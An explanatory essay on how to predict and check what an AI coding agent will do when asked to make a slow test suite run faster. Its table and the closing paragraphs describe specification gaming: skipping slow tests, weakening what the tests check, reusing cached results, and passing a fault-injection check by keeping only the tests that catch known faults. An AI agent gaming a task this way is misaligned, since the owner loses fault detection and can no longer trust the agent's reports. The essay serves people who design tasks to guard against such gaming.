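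The first question is what the owner measures, which is probably how long the tests take and whether any fail. Nobody measures whether the tests would still catch a fault in the program, so any change that brings the time to ten minutes without a failure meets the request as stated.

The next question is what the agent can do. If it can edit the program, the tests and the settings that control how they run, it can speed up the tests, change what they check, or stop some of them from running.

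Finally, it helps to ask which parts of the task a machine can do quickly. A person who spent five minutes reading each test would need about four working weeks to get through them all. The agent may need less than an hour, and it can make the same small change in 2,000 places without getting bored. But running the tests still takes 20 minutes however fast the agent reads, so a hundred full runs, one after another, would take 33 hours. The agent will therefore probably time each test once and then work on the slow parts separately.

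Several kinds of solution follow from these answers. The computer has eight processors, and 90% of the work can be shared between them. The tests also repeatedly build the same sample database, which takes 13 of the 20 minutes. The 50 slowest tests take 11 minutes in total, and some of them try a thousand random inputs where ten would be quicker.

| Change | Time afterwards | What happens to the tests |
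|---|---|---|
| Share the tests between eight processors | about 4 minutes | All run, but tests that use the same file may interfere with each other |
| Build the database once | about 7 minutes | All run, but one test may alter data that the next one needs |
| Skip the 50 slowest tests | 9 minutes | 1,950 run, and nobody checks what the others covered |
| Try fewer random inputs | depends on the tests | All run, but they check less |
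| Reuse old results where the agent thinks nothing has changed | a few seconds on a repeat run | Few run, and an overlooked change can hide a fault |

The owner presumably wants one of the first two. The third takes 50 one-line edits and satisfies the wording of the request just as well. A person might also think of skipping tests but would expect a colleague to ask first, and the owner can't assume that an agent will ask.

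The table doesn't show which of these the agent will choose. A record of what the same agent did with similar requests would help. The owner can also change the request, for instance by requiring that all 2,000 tests still run. That rules out the third change but not the fourth, because a test that tries ten inputs still counts as one test. Forbidding any edits to the tests would rule out both, but might also stop the agent from building the database only once.

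A better check is to measure whether the faster tests still do their job, which is to catch faults. The owner can put 20 different faults into copies of the program and see whether the faster tests catch every fault that the old ones caught. The agent shouldn't be able to read the list of faults, because it could then pass this check too by keeping only the tests that catch those 20.
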